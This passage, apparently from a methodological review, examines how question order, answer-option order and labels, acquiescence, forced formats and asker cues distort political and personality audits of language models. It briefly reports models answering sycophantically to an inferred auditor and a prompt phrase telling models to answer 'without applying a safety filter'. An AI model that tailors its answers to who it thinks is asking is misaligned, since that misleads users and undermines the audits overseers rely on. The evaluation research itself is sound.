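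Another experiment by Sandhan and colleagues suggests a cause of this sensitivity to order. The models had originally picked the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", for only two or three of the 120 statements. When the researchers falsified the history so that the model appeared to have given this answer to every earlier statement, the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. A model that copies its recent answers this readily may answer statement 60 differently depending on which statements come just before it. Gemini and Llama were also the two models that were sensitive to order, although four models are too few to establish a link.

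The two GPT models were stable when the statements were reordered, but their trait scores changed the most when Sandhan and colleagues moved from separate conversations to a single one. An auditor who tested them only by shuffling the statements would have missed this change. Order effects and presentation-mode effects can occur independently.

Keeping the history also made most models more consistent. In one comparison, the researchers listed the answer options in three different orders and measured the share of statements on which a model gave the same answer all three times. For GPT-4 Turbo, this share rose from 45 percent in separate conversations to 91 percent in a single one. There were exceptions. When the researchers varied the wording of the instructions instead of the order of the options, GPT-4 Turbo's consistency fell from 52.5 to 32.5 percent.

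To find out where the consistency came from, Sandhan and colleagues cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's history down to the few most recent statements and answers, then gradually lengthened it. As the history grew, the model's answers came closer to those it gave with the full conversation. The researchers conclude that earlier answers serve as examples whose pattern the model continues, an ability called in-context learning.

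A model can be consistent in this way without being more accurate. The researchers had the two GPT models play 32 fictional characters and compared the models' scores with human annotators' ratings of the characters' personalities. The error was smaller in a single conversation than in separate conversations, but only by about 7 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. Political audits have no comparable standard for checking which presentation mode comes closer to a model's true position.

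Other researchers found that history made answers less consistent. *LLMs and Personalities* reports substantial variability when the researchers shuffled the order of two personality tests, and more variability when they included the conversation history. Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, in *Personality at Scale*, also found that history increased variability, except in large models that received one question at a time, where history reduced it. Sandhan and colleagues asked one question at a time, so the two studies' results for large models may agree. The order of the questions may also matter. If every run uses the same order, the histories are similar and make the answers more alike, whereas shuffling gives each run a different history. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, extended the tests to 25 open models with between 1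 and 685 billion parameters and still found the measurements unstable.

### Many questions in one prompt

In battery presentation, the set of questions as a whole can reveal what kind of test it is, whatever order the questions are in.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, split a 100-item personality test into batches and started a new conversation for each batch. With one question per prompt, GPT-4 scored near the middle of the five-point scale on most traits. With 20 questions per prompt, its scores moved an average of 0.82 points toward traits people regard as desirable, such as higher conscientiousness and lower neuroticism. That shift equals 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. Going from one question per prompt to ten moved Llama 3's scores by 0.98 human standard deviations and GPT-3.5's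 by 0.48.

The shift was about the same whether Salecha and colleagues kept the questions in their published order, shuffled them within each trait or shuffled all of them. They attribute the shift to the models recognizing the test. When given five of the questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 correctly identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that a single question came from a personality survey shifted its answers about as much as asking it five questions at once.

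A series of Political Compass statements would presumably be just as easy to recognize, but it is harder to predict how recognition would change the answers. Most people agree that being conscientious is better than being careless, whereas the most acceptable answer to a question about taxes depends on the audience. A model might become more neutral, or it might move toward the views that its training rewarded. Salecha and colleagues expect their result to hold for other well-known tests, but say it may not hold for less familiar tests or those where no answer is clearly more desirable.

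Order had a much larger effect in an experiment on simulated survey respondents. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash answer a media survey in the role of invented Koreans, each with a written biography. The model answered all 36 items in one reply. For 1,141 of the personas, the researchers compared the survey's fixed order with a random order drawn separately for each persona. They also ran the fixed order three times on the same day to measure how much the results varied when nothing changed.

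The table shows the percentage of simulated people who used each service, next to the real survey results. Kim and Cho calculated the percentage-point changes from unrounded figures.

| Service | Real survey | Fixed order, first run | Fixed order, second run | Random order | Change from first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-form video | 69.8 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 60.1 | +26.7 |
| Paid content subscription | 22.9 | 40.1 | 39.0 | 49.8 | +9.6 |
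| Generative AI | 13.8 | 41.1 | 40.5 | 46.9 | +5.8 |
| Social networks | 61.4 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 53.2 | +3.7 |
| Metaverse | 5.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.3 | +1.6 |
| Messenger | 92.5 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 97.5 | −0.7 |
| Video streaming | 89.2 | 64.1 | 63.5 | 62.7 | −1.5 |
| YouTube | 93.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Randomizing the question order significantly changed the first five results. The largest difference between any two fixed-order runs was 2.8 points. The top four changes exceeded this, but the metaverse change did not. Without the repeated runs, a reader could not tell whether a 3.7-point shift was real or ordinary variation.

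The short-form result probably depends on the questions just before it. In the fixed order, these were about video streaming and YouTube, which Kim and Cho suggest may have lowered the answers. The 26.7 points are the difference between one particular order and an average over many random ones, so two particular orders could differ by more.

However, the average error across all eight services, relative to the real survey, fell only from 16.8 to 14.8 points. Reordering can therefore change one item drastically but a summary of many items only slightly, so an auditor who reports only a total score may miss many order effects.

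Some researchers deliberately use the influence of earlier answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, used language models to predict how real people had answered four large social surveys, including the American National Election Studies. They grouped related questions into one prompt and put those that seemed easiest to predict first, so that correct early predictions could help with later ones. This was more accurate than asking one question per prompt in 46 of 48 comparisons. Part of the gain may have come from the additional real answers by the same person that a grouped prompt contained. In a separate test on one of the surveys, random ordering lowered accuracy, and grouping unrelated questions lowered it more.

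In an audit of a model's own political lean, by contrast, a chance answer early in the questionnaire can influence the rest because the model draws on its earlier answers.

### Asking the second question after both possible answers

An ordinary sequential test shows only the conversation that actually took place. If a model answers "yes" to question A 95 percent of the time, nearly every run shows how it answers question B after a "yes", and hardly any show how it answers B after a "no". Kang avoids this with a procedure called forced branching, which works for pairs of two-option questions and requires access to the model's token probabilities:

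1. Ask question A in a new conversation and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no", rescaled to sum to one.
2. Make two copies of the conversation. Enter "yes" as the model's answer in one copy and "no" in the other.
3. Ask question B in each copy and read the probabilities again.
4. Start again with B first and A second.

Since the model receives only text, a "no" that the researcher enters has the same effect as a "no" that the model generated. Multiplying the probabilities from the two turns gives the probability of each pair of answers:

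p_AB(a, b) = p_A(a) · K_AB(b | a)

Here p_A(a) is the probability of answer a to question A when A comes first, and K_AB(b | a) is the probability of then giving answer b to question B. In a hypothetical example, a model answers "yes" to A with probability 0.6, then "yes" to B with probability 0.9 after a "yes" and 0.3 after a "no". The probability of two "yes" answers is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the probability of "no" followed by "yes" is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The model therefore answers "yes" to B with probability 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66 when B comes second. If it answers "yes" to B with probability 0.50 when B comes first, asking A beforehand raises the probability by 0.16.

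Measuring A and B in separate conversations and multiplying the results would not work, because this assumes that the answer to A does not influence B, which is what is being tested.

Kang defines a marginal order effect for each question, which is the change in its probability of "yes" when it comes second instead of first:

OE_A = p_BA(A = yes) − p_AB(A = yes)

OE_B = p_AB(B = yes) − p_BA(B = yes)

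The order-sensitivity score, OSS, adds the two sizes and ignores their signs:

OSS = |OE_A| + |OE_B|

It ranges from 0, when order makes no difference, to 2, when both answers reverse completely.

### An equality that holds in human surveys

Order can also change how often the two answers differ from each other. Kang measures this with

q = P_AB(answers differ) − P_BA(answers differ).

The QQ equality (short for "quantum question") states that q = 0. Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer derived it in 2013 from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. In their model, answering a question changes the respondent's state of mind, and the next answer depends on that changed state. The prediction has no parameters that can be adjusted to fit the data. In 2014, Wang, Busemeyer and two colleagues tested it on 72 datasets, mostly from national surveys, and found that it held closely. In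 the Clinton–Gore poll, for instance, OSS is 0.15, but the two answers differed for 22.1 percent of respondents in one order and 22.5 percent in the other.

The equality does not show that there is anything quantum about people or models. Kang proves that a very simple rule also produces it. Suppose that with probability r a respondent repeats the first answer, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Let u and v be the probabilities of "yes" to A and to B when each comes first. The answers can differ only if the respondent does not repeat, so

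P(answers differ) = (1 − r) · [u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v].

Swapping u and v leaves this formula unchanged, so it gives the same value for both question orders and q is exactly zero. The rule still creates an order effect, OE_B = r(u − v). Wang and colleagues rejected a rule of this kind for people because it predicts larger order effects where u and v are further apart, but the correlation in their data was only 0.04.

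For language models, repetition is a more plausible explanation, since Sandhan and colleagues found two models that copied falsified answers without exception. Kang also derives what happens if a model repeats "yes" and "no" at different rates, r_yes and r_no:

q = (r_no − r_yes)(u − v)

The value of q is −0.12 when r_yes = 0.6, r_no = 0.2, u = 0.7 and v = 0.4. Violating the equality in this pattern across many question pairs would suggest that a model tends to keep agreeing once it has agreed. The test works only if the answers vary enough to estimate the rates.

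Kang tried the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters. Of the 18 question pairs, ten came from well-known surveys and five were new. The other three were survey pairs with the names changed, such as Clinton and Gore to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check whether the model had memorized poll results. If any q within 0.02 of zero counts as a match, the equality held for 5 pairs and failed for 13.

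The order effects were mostly large. Half of the pairs had an OSS above 0.66, although four were below 0.03. Many of the survey pairs are well known for producing order effects in people, so this is not a typical sample of questions.

Kang's pair s1-07 shows how a model can satisfy the equality and still be very sensitive to order. The table gives the probability of each pair of answers, with the first answer listed first.

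| Order | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, yes | No, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.387 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.613 |
| B, then A | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

When A comes first, each question receives a "yes" with probability 0.387. When B comes first, neither ever does. OE_A is therefore 0 − 0.387 = −0.387, and OE_B is 0.387 − 0 = +0.387, which gives an OSS of 0.77. But the two answers never differ in either order, so q is zero, and an auditor who checked only the equality would miss this large order effect.

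The model answered with the letters A and B, and Kang ran each survey pair twice, swapping which letter stood for which answer. The figures in the table, including the 0.387, are averages of the two runs. Kang's results for the separate runs imply that the probability of two "yes" answers was about 0.68 with one assignment of letters and 0.09 with the other. Swapping the letters changed whether the equality held for four of the 13 pairs with letter labels.

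Kang also compares |q| with OSS. If |q| is larger, shifts in the individual answers can't fully account for the change in how the two answers relate to each other. No pair clearly met this condition, though the calculation was inconclusive for a few.

### When one answer takes nearly all the probability

Most of these results came from probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Kang calls a question pair saturated if one answer gets a probability above 99 percent in more than half of the pair's measurements, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. For eight of the pairs, Kang also told the model to answer as an average American adult would have in a given year, and seven were still saturated. That instruction made some answers less predictable in another sense, raising one pair's OSS from 0.01 to 1.00.

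A software fault is an unlikely explanation, because the two answer letters together received almost all of the probability, and the answers Kang sampled at random in spot checks matched the measured probabilities.

Saturation distorts the apparent size of an order effect. A model produces a raw score for every possible token, and the probability of "yes" in a two-way choice depends on the gap d between the scores of "yes" and "no":

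p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose an earlier question lowers the gap between the raw scores for "yes" and "no" by 1. If the gap was 0, the probability of "yes" falls from 50 to 27 percent. If it was 6, the probability falls from 99.75 to 99.33 percent. The change in the gap is the same in both cases, but an auditor who reports percentage points would find a large order effect in the first and almost none in the second. A shift in the gap from 6 to −6 would flip the answer almost completely. Order effects therefore tend to look either negligible or total in a saturated model, where the probabilities are already close to 0 or 100 percent.

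Deterministic answers also weaken any conclusion from the QQ equality. If a model always gives the same answers to two questions asked in a given order, the equality holds whenever the two answers differ in both orders or agree in both orders. Very different processes could produce this result.

Treating token probabilities as public opinion has a deeper problem, which would remain even without saturation. If 60 percent of Americans favor a policy, the figure describes a disagreement among people, whereas a model's 60 percent probability for "favor" describes how often one system would produce that word. Drawing 1,000 answers from the model is like asking one undecided person 1,000 times. With saturation, even this variation almost disappears. A probability of 99.7 percent for "yes" does not mean that the model represents a public in which three people in a thousand disagree.

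Kang lists several possible causes without choosing among them. Training a model to follow instructions may make its answers less varied, the single-letter format may exaggerate its certainty, or the model may have a strong preference that would show up in any format. Earlier models had the opposite problem. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found that models without instruction training gave nearly equal probability to all the answers, whatever the question, once the researchers averaged over the order of the options. Neither pattern resembles the spread of opinions in a population.

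Kang's pilot covers one small model, in English, with one answer format, and Kang does not claim that its result holds for models in general. But near-certain answers also occur elsewhere. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models answered a clinical questionnaire in the role of patients, 50 times per condition with ordinary random sampling. For 30 percent of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 scores were identical.

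Kang discusses combining many personas or several models to get variation that resembles a population's. However, violations of the QQ equality in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so a mixture could satisfy the equality even if none of its members did. Kang therefore recommends reporting the members' results as well.

### What is known about political questionnaires

Several early political audits gave models the whole questionnaire in sequence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite four from 2023 that used the Political Compass or voting-advice questionnaires. In their own sequential experiment, models answered 25 questions from a US census survey, and each prompt included a summary of the model's earlier answers. They trained a classifier to distinguish these questionnaires from ones completed by people, and it was right more than 90 percent of the time for every model. With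 questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies, it was right at least 99 percent of the time.

Answering the census questions in sequence did not make the models resemble members of the public, who combine their answers in recognizable ways. The researchers always asked the questions in the same order, so they did not measure the effect of question order.

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) did vary the order. They collected answers to the same political questions 100 times, with a new random order in each round, and reported that ChatGPT had a systematic lean toward the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in Britain. Randomizing is a good precaution, because the average over 100 orders does not depend on any single one. It does not show how much order matters, though. The variance of the score S across rounds has two parts:

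Var(S) = Var(average score for each order) + average of Var(S within one order)

Order effects and random sampling both make a model's answers vary between rounds. If each round uses a different question order, the researcher can measure only the combined variation. Separating the two sources requires repeated runs in the same order, such as those Kim and Cho used for their media survey.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and one of the study's critics, reported an order effect in a social media post quoted in Pixel Envy's *Claims About ChatGPT’s Supposed Liberal Bias Are Wildly Overstated*. He wrote that flipping the questions in the prompt changed the bias from Democratic to Republican. Such a reversal would be far more serious for an audit than a shift of a few points, but the post includes no figures, and Narayanan adds that the prompt was so long that the model seemed to forget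 its task. Willison, in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, notes that the study tested an older GPT-3 model, not ChatGPT itself. The reversal may therefore reflect an early model's difficulty with long prompts, and is weak evidence about the models in use today.

No published study appears to have shuffled a political questionnaire within one conversation, compared the results with repeated runs in a fixed order, and reported how much the political score changed. In the closest studies, Kang used political questions but did not calculate a political lean, and Li and colleagues measured how well models predicted real voters' answers.

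The existing experiments are consistent with question order having either a small or a large effect on a political score, depending on whether the changes in individual answers cancel. If a new order shifts the contribution of each of the Political Compass's 18 economic statements by about the same amount s, in independent directions, the economic sum typically changes by s times the square root of 18, or about 4.2s. If all the shifts go the same way, the sum changes by 18s. The shifts may partly cancel even if a model copies its earlier answers, because repeating "agree" moves the score left on some statements and right on others. The result would also depend on the model's first answer.

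## The order, labels and direction of the answer options

Presenting each question in its own conversation removes the influence of earlier questions, but the order of the answer options and the letters or numbers that usually label them can still affect the model's answers. If the question is a statement to agree or disagree with, agreement counts as either the left-wing or the right-wing answer. A model that reacts to these features can receive a political score that has little to do with the content of the questions.

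### Response order and agreement in human surveys

A response-order effect is a change in the answer caused by the order of the options. People who read the options tend to favor those near the top (primacy), while people who hear an interviewer read them aloud tend to favor the last ones (recency). In 1987, the survey researchers Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin explained both patterns by how much thought people give each option. Readers start at the top, and some stop at the first acceptable answer. Listeners have little time to think about the first option before the interviewer moves on, and they remember the last one best when they answer.

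Allyson Holbrook, Krosnick and two colleagues followed up in 2007 with a study of spoken questions that had two possible answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) cite both papers and describe the effects in people as generally modest, with recency appearing more often than primacy in surveys.

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Researchers can detect it by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. In a hypothetical survey, 60 percent of one half agree that taxes on the rich are too high, and 55 percent of the other half agree that they are not too high. These add up to 115 percent, so about 15 percent of people would apparently have agreed with either version. This extra agreement mostly cancels out in the total score if a questionnaire has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing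 statements, but it shifts the score if most of the statements lean one way.

### Which position models favor

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of political, religious and social attitudes. The study altered the question wording and the structure of the answer options in ten ways and collected more than 167,000 simulated interviews. All nine models chose the last option disproportionately often. Larger models were generally more robust, but every model was sensitive to paraphrases and to several changes at once. Kang cites an expanded version of the study with 18 models and 334,800 interviews.

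The models received the options as written text, but in this experiment their answers looked more like those of people surveyed by telephone, who tend to favor later options, than those of people reading a questionnaire, who tend to favor earlier ones (primacy).

Williams and colleagues measured how far such a bias can move an average answer. They used Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, and 193 questions from the World Values Survey. In one version, the prompt told the model to answer as a member of a particular group, such as Germans or conservatives. In the other, they used OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3-mini variants that its developers had trained further on posts from Reddit forums for each group. The researchers reversed the order of the options for a random half of the answers. They then converted every answer back to the original scale, from 0 to 1, so the two halves should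 have had the same average if order made no difference.

| Group | Prompted model, original order | Prompted model, reversed | Difference | OpinionGPT, original order | OpinionGPT, reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Conservatives | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Germans | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
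| Middle Easterners | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

(Some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.) The average was higher in the original order for every group, which again points to a preference for later options. Across all groups, the averages for the two orders differed by about 0.20.

The error in any single order is only about half of that. If the preference for later options shifts the model's average answer by b toward the end of the list, and the average would be m without this preference, then the original order gives m + b. The reversed order gives m − b, because the list now ends at the opposite end of the scale. With averages of 0.47 and 0.26, m is about 0.37 and b about 0.10. Adjacent answers to a four-option question are 0.33 apart, so the order of the list moves the average by almost a third of a step in either direction.

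The conservative and liberal personas differed by only 0.04 in the original order. An order effect of 0.20 could therefore easily hide a difference between two groups, although the 0.04 gap does not measure the personas' politics, because the 193 questions do not all run from left to right. Williams and colleagues suspect that the effect was so large because the model is small. Rupprecht and colleagues' result for larger models supports this, although all nine models they tested showed the bias.

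### Position and label

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' work on the US census survey seems to contradict the recency finding. A summary of that project, *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs*, covers 43 models and reports that the order and labels of the options governed their answers. One example was a preference for whichever answer was labeled A. Since A normally comes first, this preference looks like primacy unless the researcher separates the letter from the position. Kang's letter-swapping test on one small model shows that the letters alone can have a large effect.

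Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, separate the effect of answer order from the effect of letter labels by testing four arrangements of the Political Compass options. They reverse the answers, the letters, both or neither. The table shows where the two extreme answers appear in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Answer listed first | Answer with the letter A |
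|---|---|---|
| Original | strongly disagree | strongly disagree |
| Answers reversed | strongly agree | strongly agree |
| Letters reversed | strongly disagree | strongly agree |
| Both reversed | strongly agree | strongly disagree |

A model that always picks the first position will choose "strongly disagree" in two arrangements and "strongly agree" in the other two. So will a model that always picks the letter A, but the pairs of arrangements will be different. Using all four arrangements equally often, a method called counterbalancing, cancels the effects of both tendencies, and comparing the results shows which tendency the model has. An auditor who uses only the original arrangement cannot tell whether a model that keeps answering "strongly disagree" is responding to the position, the letter or the meaning of the words.

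Counterbalancing the options does not correct for acquiescence, because a model that always agrees will choose "Strongly agree" in all four arrangements.

Some models in these studies favor the last option and others favor the letter A, so an auditor also can't correct for the bias by subtracting the same number of points from every model's score. The auditor has to measure each model's bias separately.

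### How a fixed choice becomes a political position

Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the Political Compass scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. By their calculation, a model that always picks the first option scores about 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis. Such a model would appear clearly authoritarian, even though its answers don't depend on what the statements say.

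The number of statements in each direction explains most of this result. On the economic axis, agreement moves the score to the right for nine statements and to the left for nine, so identical answers to all 18 cancel. The 43 social statements split 31 to 12. On average, going from one extreme answer to the other changes the social score by 0.47 points, which places each extreme about 0.235 points from a random answer. (Random answers average zero on both axes, because the constants in the scoring formula offset answer weights that are negative on average.) Twelve statements in one direction cancel twelve in the other, leaving 19:

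19 × 0.235 ≈ 4.5

This is close to the reported 4.36. The small gap arises because the statements do not all have the same weight.

The sign of the result is more doubtful. Debevc and colleagues say that the first option is "strongly disagree", but +4.36 fits "strongly agree" better. Agreement is the authoritarian answer to most of the social statements, such as the one that calls discipline the most important thing for children to learn, so a model that strongly disagreed with everything should land near −4.4, on the libertarian side. The distortion is about equally large either way, but its direction depends on which end of the scale the auditor lists first and on whether the model tends to choose the first or the last option.

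Most models respond to the statements at least some of the time. Suppose a model follows the content with probability 1 − r and otherwise picks a fixed position. Let S be the score it would receive from content alone and B the score for always picking that position. Because the test adds up weights, the expected score is

(1 − r) · S + r · B.

In a hypothetical example, S is −5 on the social axis and r is 0.3. If "strongly agree" is in the position the model favors, B is 4.36 and the model scores 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 4.36, or about −2.2. If the auditor reverses the list, B becomes −4.36 and the score is about −4.8. The model's views are the same in both cases, but an auditor would call it mildly libertarian with the first order and strongly libertarian with the second.

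Averaging over the two orders gives −3.5. This removes the push toward one end of the scale, but the result is still closer to zero than −5 because 30 percent of the answers did not depend on the statements. Response bias can therefore make a model look more moderate even after counterbalancing. If none of a model's answers depended on the statements, it would average zero and look centrist.

Debevc and colleagues found a model of this kind in Gemma 3 1B, the smallest they tested, which scored near the center of the compass. About 50 percent of its individual answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, the share expected by chance. That share stayed at 50 percent even when the prompt told the model to answer as a supporter of a particular ideology, so its central score shows only that it wasn't responding to the content of the questions.

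### Agreeing with a lopsided questionnaire

Because of the same imbalance, a model's tendency to agree with statements registers as a political leaning. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded all 62 statements by hand for a study of how models respond to the asker's stated politics. They judged agreement to be the right-wing answer for 36 statements and the left-wing answer for 20, and classified the other six as non-political.

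They then scored the answers on a scale of their own. "Strongly agree" counts as +2, "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "strongly disagree" as −2. For left-wing statements, the sign is reversed, so that positive numbers always mean right. A respondent who answers "agree" to everything receives an average of

(36 − 20) / 62 ≈ +0.26.

Answering "strongly agree" throughout doubles this to +0.52. Nearly all of the drift comes from the social statements. Törnberg and Schimmel count 25 right-wing and 10 left-wing items among these, compared with 11 right-wing and 10 left-wing items among the economic statements. This matches the scoring that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, in which giving the same answer to every statement moves the social score but leaves the economic score at zero.

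However, the two ways of scoring are not interchangeable. The reconstructed official scoring gives weight to every statement except one about monopolies, so it counts all six that Törnberg and Schimmel treat as non-political, including one about astrology.

The 0.26 figure is for a respondent who agrees with everything, and ordinary acquiescence would have a smaller effect. If a respondent ignores the content and answers "agree" with probability a and "disagree" otherwise, the average is 0.26 × (2a − 1). Agreeing 60 percent of the time shifts the average by only 0.05, and agreeing 50 percent of the time does not shift it at all. The imbalance therefore pushes a respondent to the right only when combined with a tendency to agree.

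Törnberg and Schimmel gave the test to six models from five developers, and all six scored left of zero. Llama 4 Maverick averaged −0.42, and the other five, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored between −1.10 and −1.23. The researchers argue that the imbalance strengthens the evidence for a left lean. If models tend to agree with statements, as people do, the questionnaire pushes their scores to the right, yet they still score on the left. With a balanced set of statements, they would presumably have scored further left.

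This argument depends on the models agreeing too readily. A model that tends to disagree would instead look more left-wing than its responses to the content warranted. Törnberg and Schimmel labeled the strongest agreement A and the strongest disagreement D, so if the options appeared in alphabetical order, a preference for the last option, like the recency bias that Rupprecht and colleagues found, would have had the same effect.

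But either habit could have only a limited effect. A model that gave the same answer to all 62 statements would score no lower than −0.52, the score for always answering "strongly disagree". Five of the six models scored at least twice as far to the left, so they must have agreed with some statements and disagreed with others based on what the statements said. Llama 4 Maverick's −0.42 is within the range that constant disagreement could produce, so its Political Compass score alone can't show whether its answers depended on the statements' content. The model also leaned left on the two sets of Pew questions in the same study.

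Debevc and colleagues show more directly what happens when a model agrees more often. Some of their prompts told the model to accept the premise of each statement "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, social scores were more authoritarian with this instruction in all 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting, by between 0.59 and 3.12 points. Economic scores rose by at most 0.81 and hardly changed in some combinations. Average agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by 1.32 on a scale from 0 to 3.

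If the instruction mainly increases agreement, the balance of the statements should lead to a large social shift and a small economic one, as happened here. The result also supports the view that constant agreement, rather than constant disagreement, produces an authoritarian score.

### Forced and open answers

The Political Compass has no neutral option, and many auditors forbid the model to decline or explain itself. Pollsters also have to decide whether to accept "don't know" as an answer. Without that option, Tourangeau and Rasinski would have recorded opinions on the Monetary Control Bill that many of their respondents did not have.

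*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) compared models' forced and open answers and became a standard criticism of political audits. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its findings. Models' answers flipped when Röttger's team forced them into the multiple-choice format, and changed again when the team paraphrased the prompt slightly or let the models write freely. The models Röttger's team tested are now several generations old.

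Forcing a choice can change the result in two ways, by removing balanced replies and by shifting which side the model favors. In a hypothetical test, someone asks a model 100 times, with no restrictions on its answer, whether gun laws should be stricter. The model sets out both sides in 85 replies, favors stricter laws in 10, and favors looser ones in 5. If forcing a choice only removed the balanced replies, the model would choose "stricter" in 10 of every 15 cases, or 67 percent. If it actually chooses "stricter" 95 percent of the time, the format has also shifted its position by the remaining 28 points. Even without this shift, the forced result would poorly represent what users see, since 85 percent of them receive a reply that takes no side.

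Some methods of forcing an answer also hide how unlikely the model was to give one. In their main experiment, Debevc and colleagues read the model's probabilities for the four valid letters and rescaled them to sum to one. The rescaled figures don't show whether the four letters together had a probability of 100 percent or only 2 percent, as they might if the model would almost always begin with an explanation. Törnberg and Schimmel let the models generate a reply and excluded those from which they couldn't extract an answer, which made up 6.8 percent of the replies in the first phase of their study and 5.5 percent in the second.

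Debevc and colleagues compared their method with one closer to ordinary use, in which the model first replied to the statement in its own words. They then added a phrase such as "Final answer key:" and read the probabilities of the four letters. They used English prompts and eight open models from 2025, four each from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. The Qwen models can produce a long passage of reasoning before they reply, and the researchers tested them with this feature on and off.

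Writing a reply first moved the average economic score 0.65 points to the left and the average social score 0.72 points in the libertarian direction, compared with choosing a letter directly. These averages are uncertain because only 12 prompts per model were the same under both methods, and the intervals that allow for differences between models include zero. With reasoning switched on, the shifts were larger and clearer, at 1.91 and 1.54 points.

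The forced format did not create the left lean in these models, since their scores were further from the center when they had room to explain themselves. The method may partly explain why the chance to hedge did not bring the scores closer to the center. The models still had to choose one of four options at the end, so a reply that presented both sides evenly could not count as neutral. The researchers' list of qualifying phrases matched 28.6 percent of the written replies, but it could not distinguish hedging from ordinary careful wording.

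The last step, converting the written reply to a letter, also introduces some error. When a written reply ended with an explicit position, the letter matched it in 95 percent of cases overall but in only 75.3 percent for Gemma 3 1B. Conversion errors are therefore unlikely to explain shifts of more than a point in the larger models.

A comparison within the Qwen family isolates the reasoning feature better, because far more prompts matched. Switching reasoning on moved the economic score 0.33 points to the left (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.56). The social score moved by 0.20 points on average, but one of the four models moved in the opposite direction and the interval includes zero. Debevc and colleagues used the developer's recommended sampling settings, which differ between the two modes, so reasoning may not account for the whole shift.

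Libovický's *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* used the World Values Survey rather than the Political Compass. It asked models the questions in three languages and compared their answers with those of people in five countries. The results differed significantly depending on whether the model answered immediately or reasoned first, and also depended on whether the software always took the most probable answer or drew one at random. Depending on the setup, a researcher could overestimate or underestimate how closely a model's values resembled those of the human respondents.

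## What the wording and the stated asker tell the model

Counterbalancing the answer options removes the effect of their order, but it does not change the question's wording or what the respondent concludes about the asker.

### How people adjust to the person asking

Virginia elected Douglas Wilder, a black Democrat, as governor in 1989, after every published preelection poll had overestimated his share of the vote. Finkel, Guterbock and Borg (1991), in *Race-of-Interviewer Effects in a Preelection Poll*, found that white respondents' stated vote intention differed by 8 to 11 percentage points depending on the interviewer's race. The difference was largest among white Democrats and people unsure how they would vote. Finkel and colleagues suggest that some white voters saw support for Wilder as the respectable answer, especially when talking to a black interviewer.

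Survey researchers call this an interviewer effect. It makes a poll's result depend on which interviewers the polling company employs. A company with equal numbers of black and white interviewers would have reported white voters' support for Wilder as 4 to 5.5 points higher than a company with only white interviewers would have.

People also adjust what they say when the subject isn't embarrassing. In a 1978 experiment by E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes, participants read about a person whose behavior could look good or bad, then described that person for a reader. They wrote more favorable descriptions when the experimenters had told them the reader liked the person. Psychologists call this audience tuning. In *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences* (Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins, 2022), participants wrote for two audiences with opposite opinions and adjusted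 their message to each.

An academic affiliation can also be a cue. In an experiment in *Telling what they want to know*, college students explained the causes of mass murder cases. Some questionnaires identified the researcher as a social scientist and others as a personality psychologist, and the students fitted their explanations to the researcher's interests.

### One added sentence

An asker cue is text that states or implies who is asking. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the views or expectations it attributes to the user. If a model is sycophantic about politics, its audit score depends on who it takes the auditor to be.

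Törnberg and Schimmel tested this on six models in April 2026. They first asked 1,643 questions with no cue: the 62 Political Compass statements, 25 questions from Pew's typology quiz and 1,556 from its American Trends Panel. They then repeated the Compass, the typology quiz and the 500 panel questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans, this time under six conditions that differed only in what the prompt said about the asker. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

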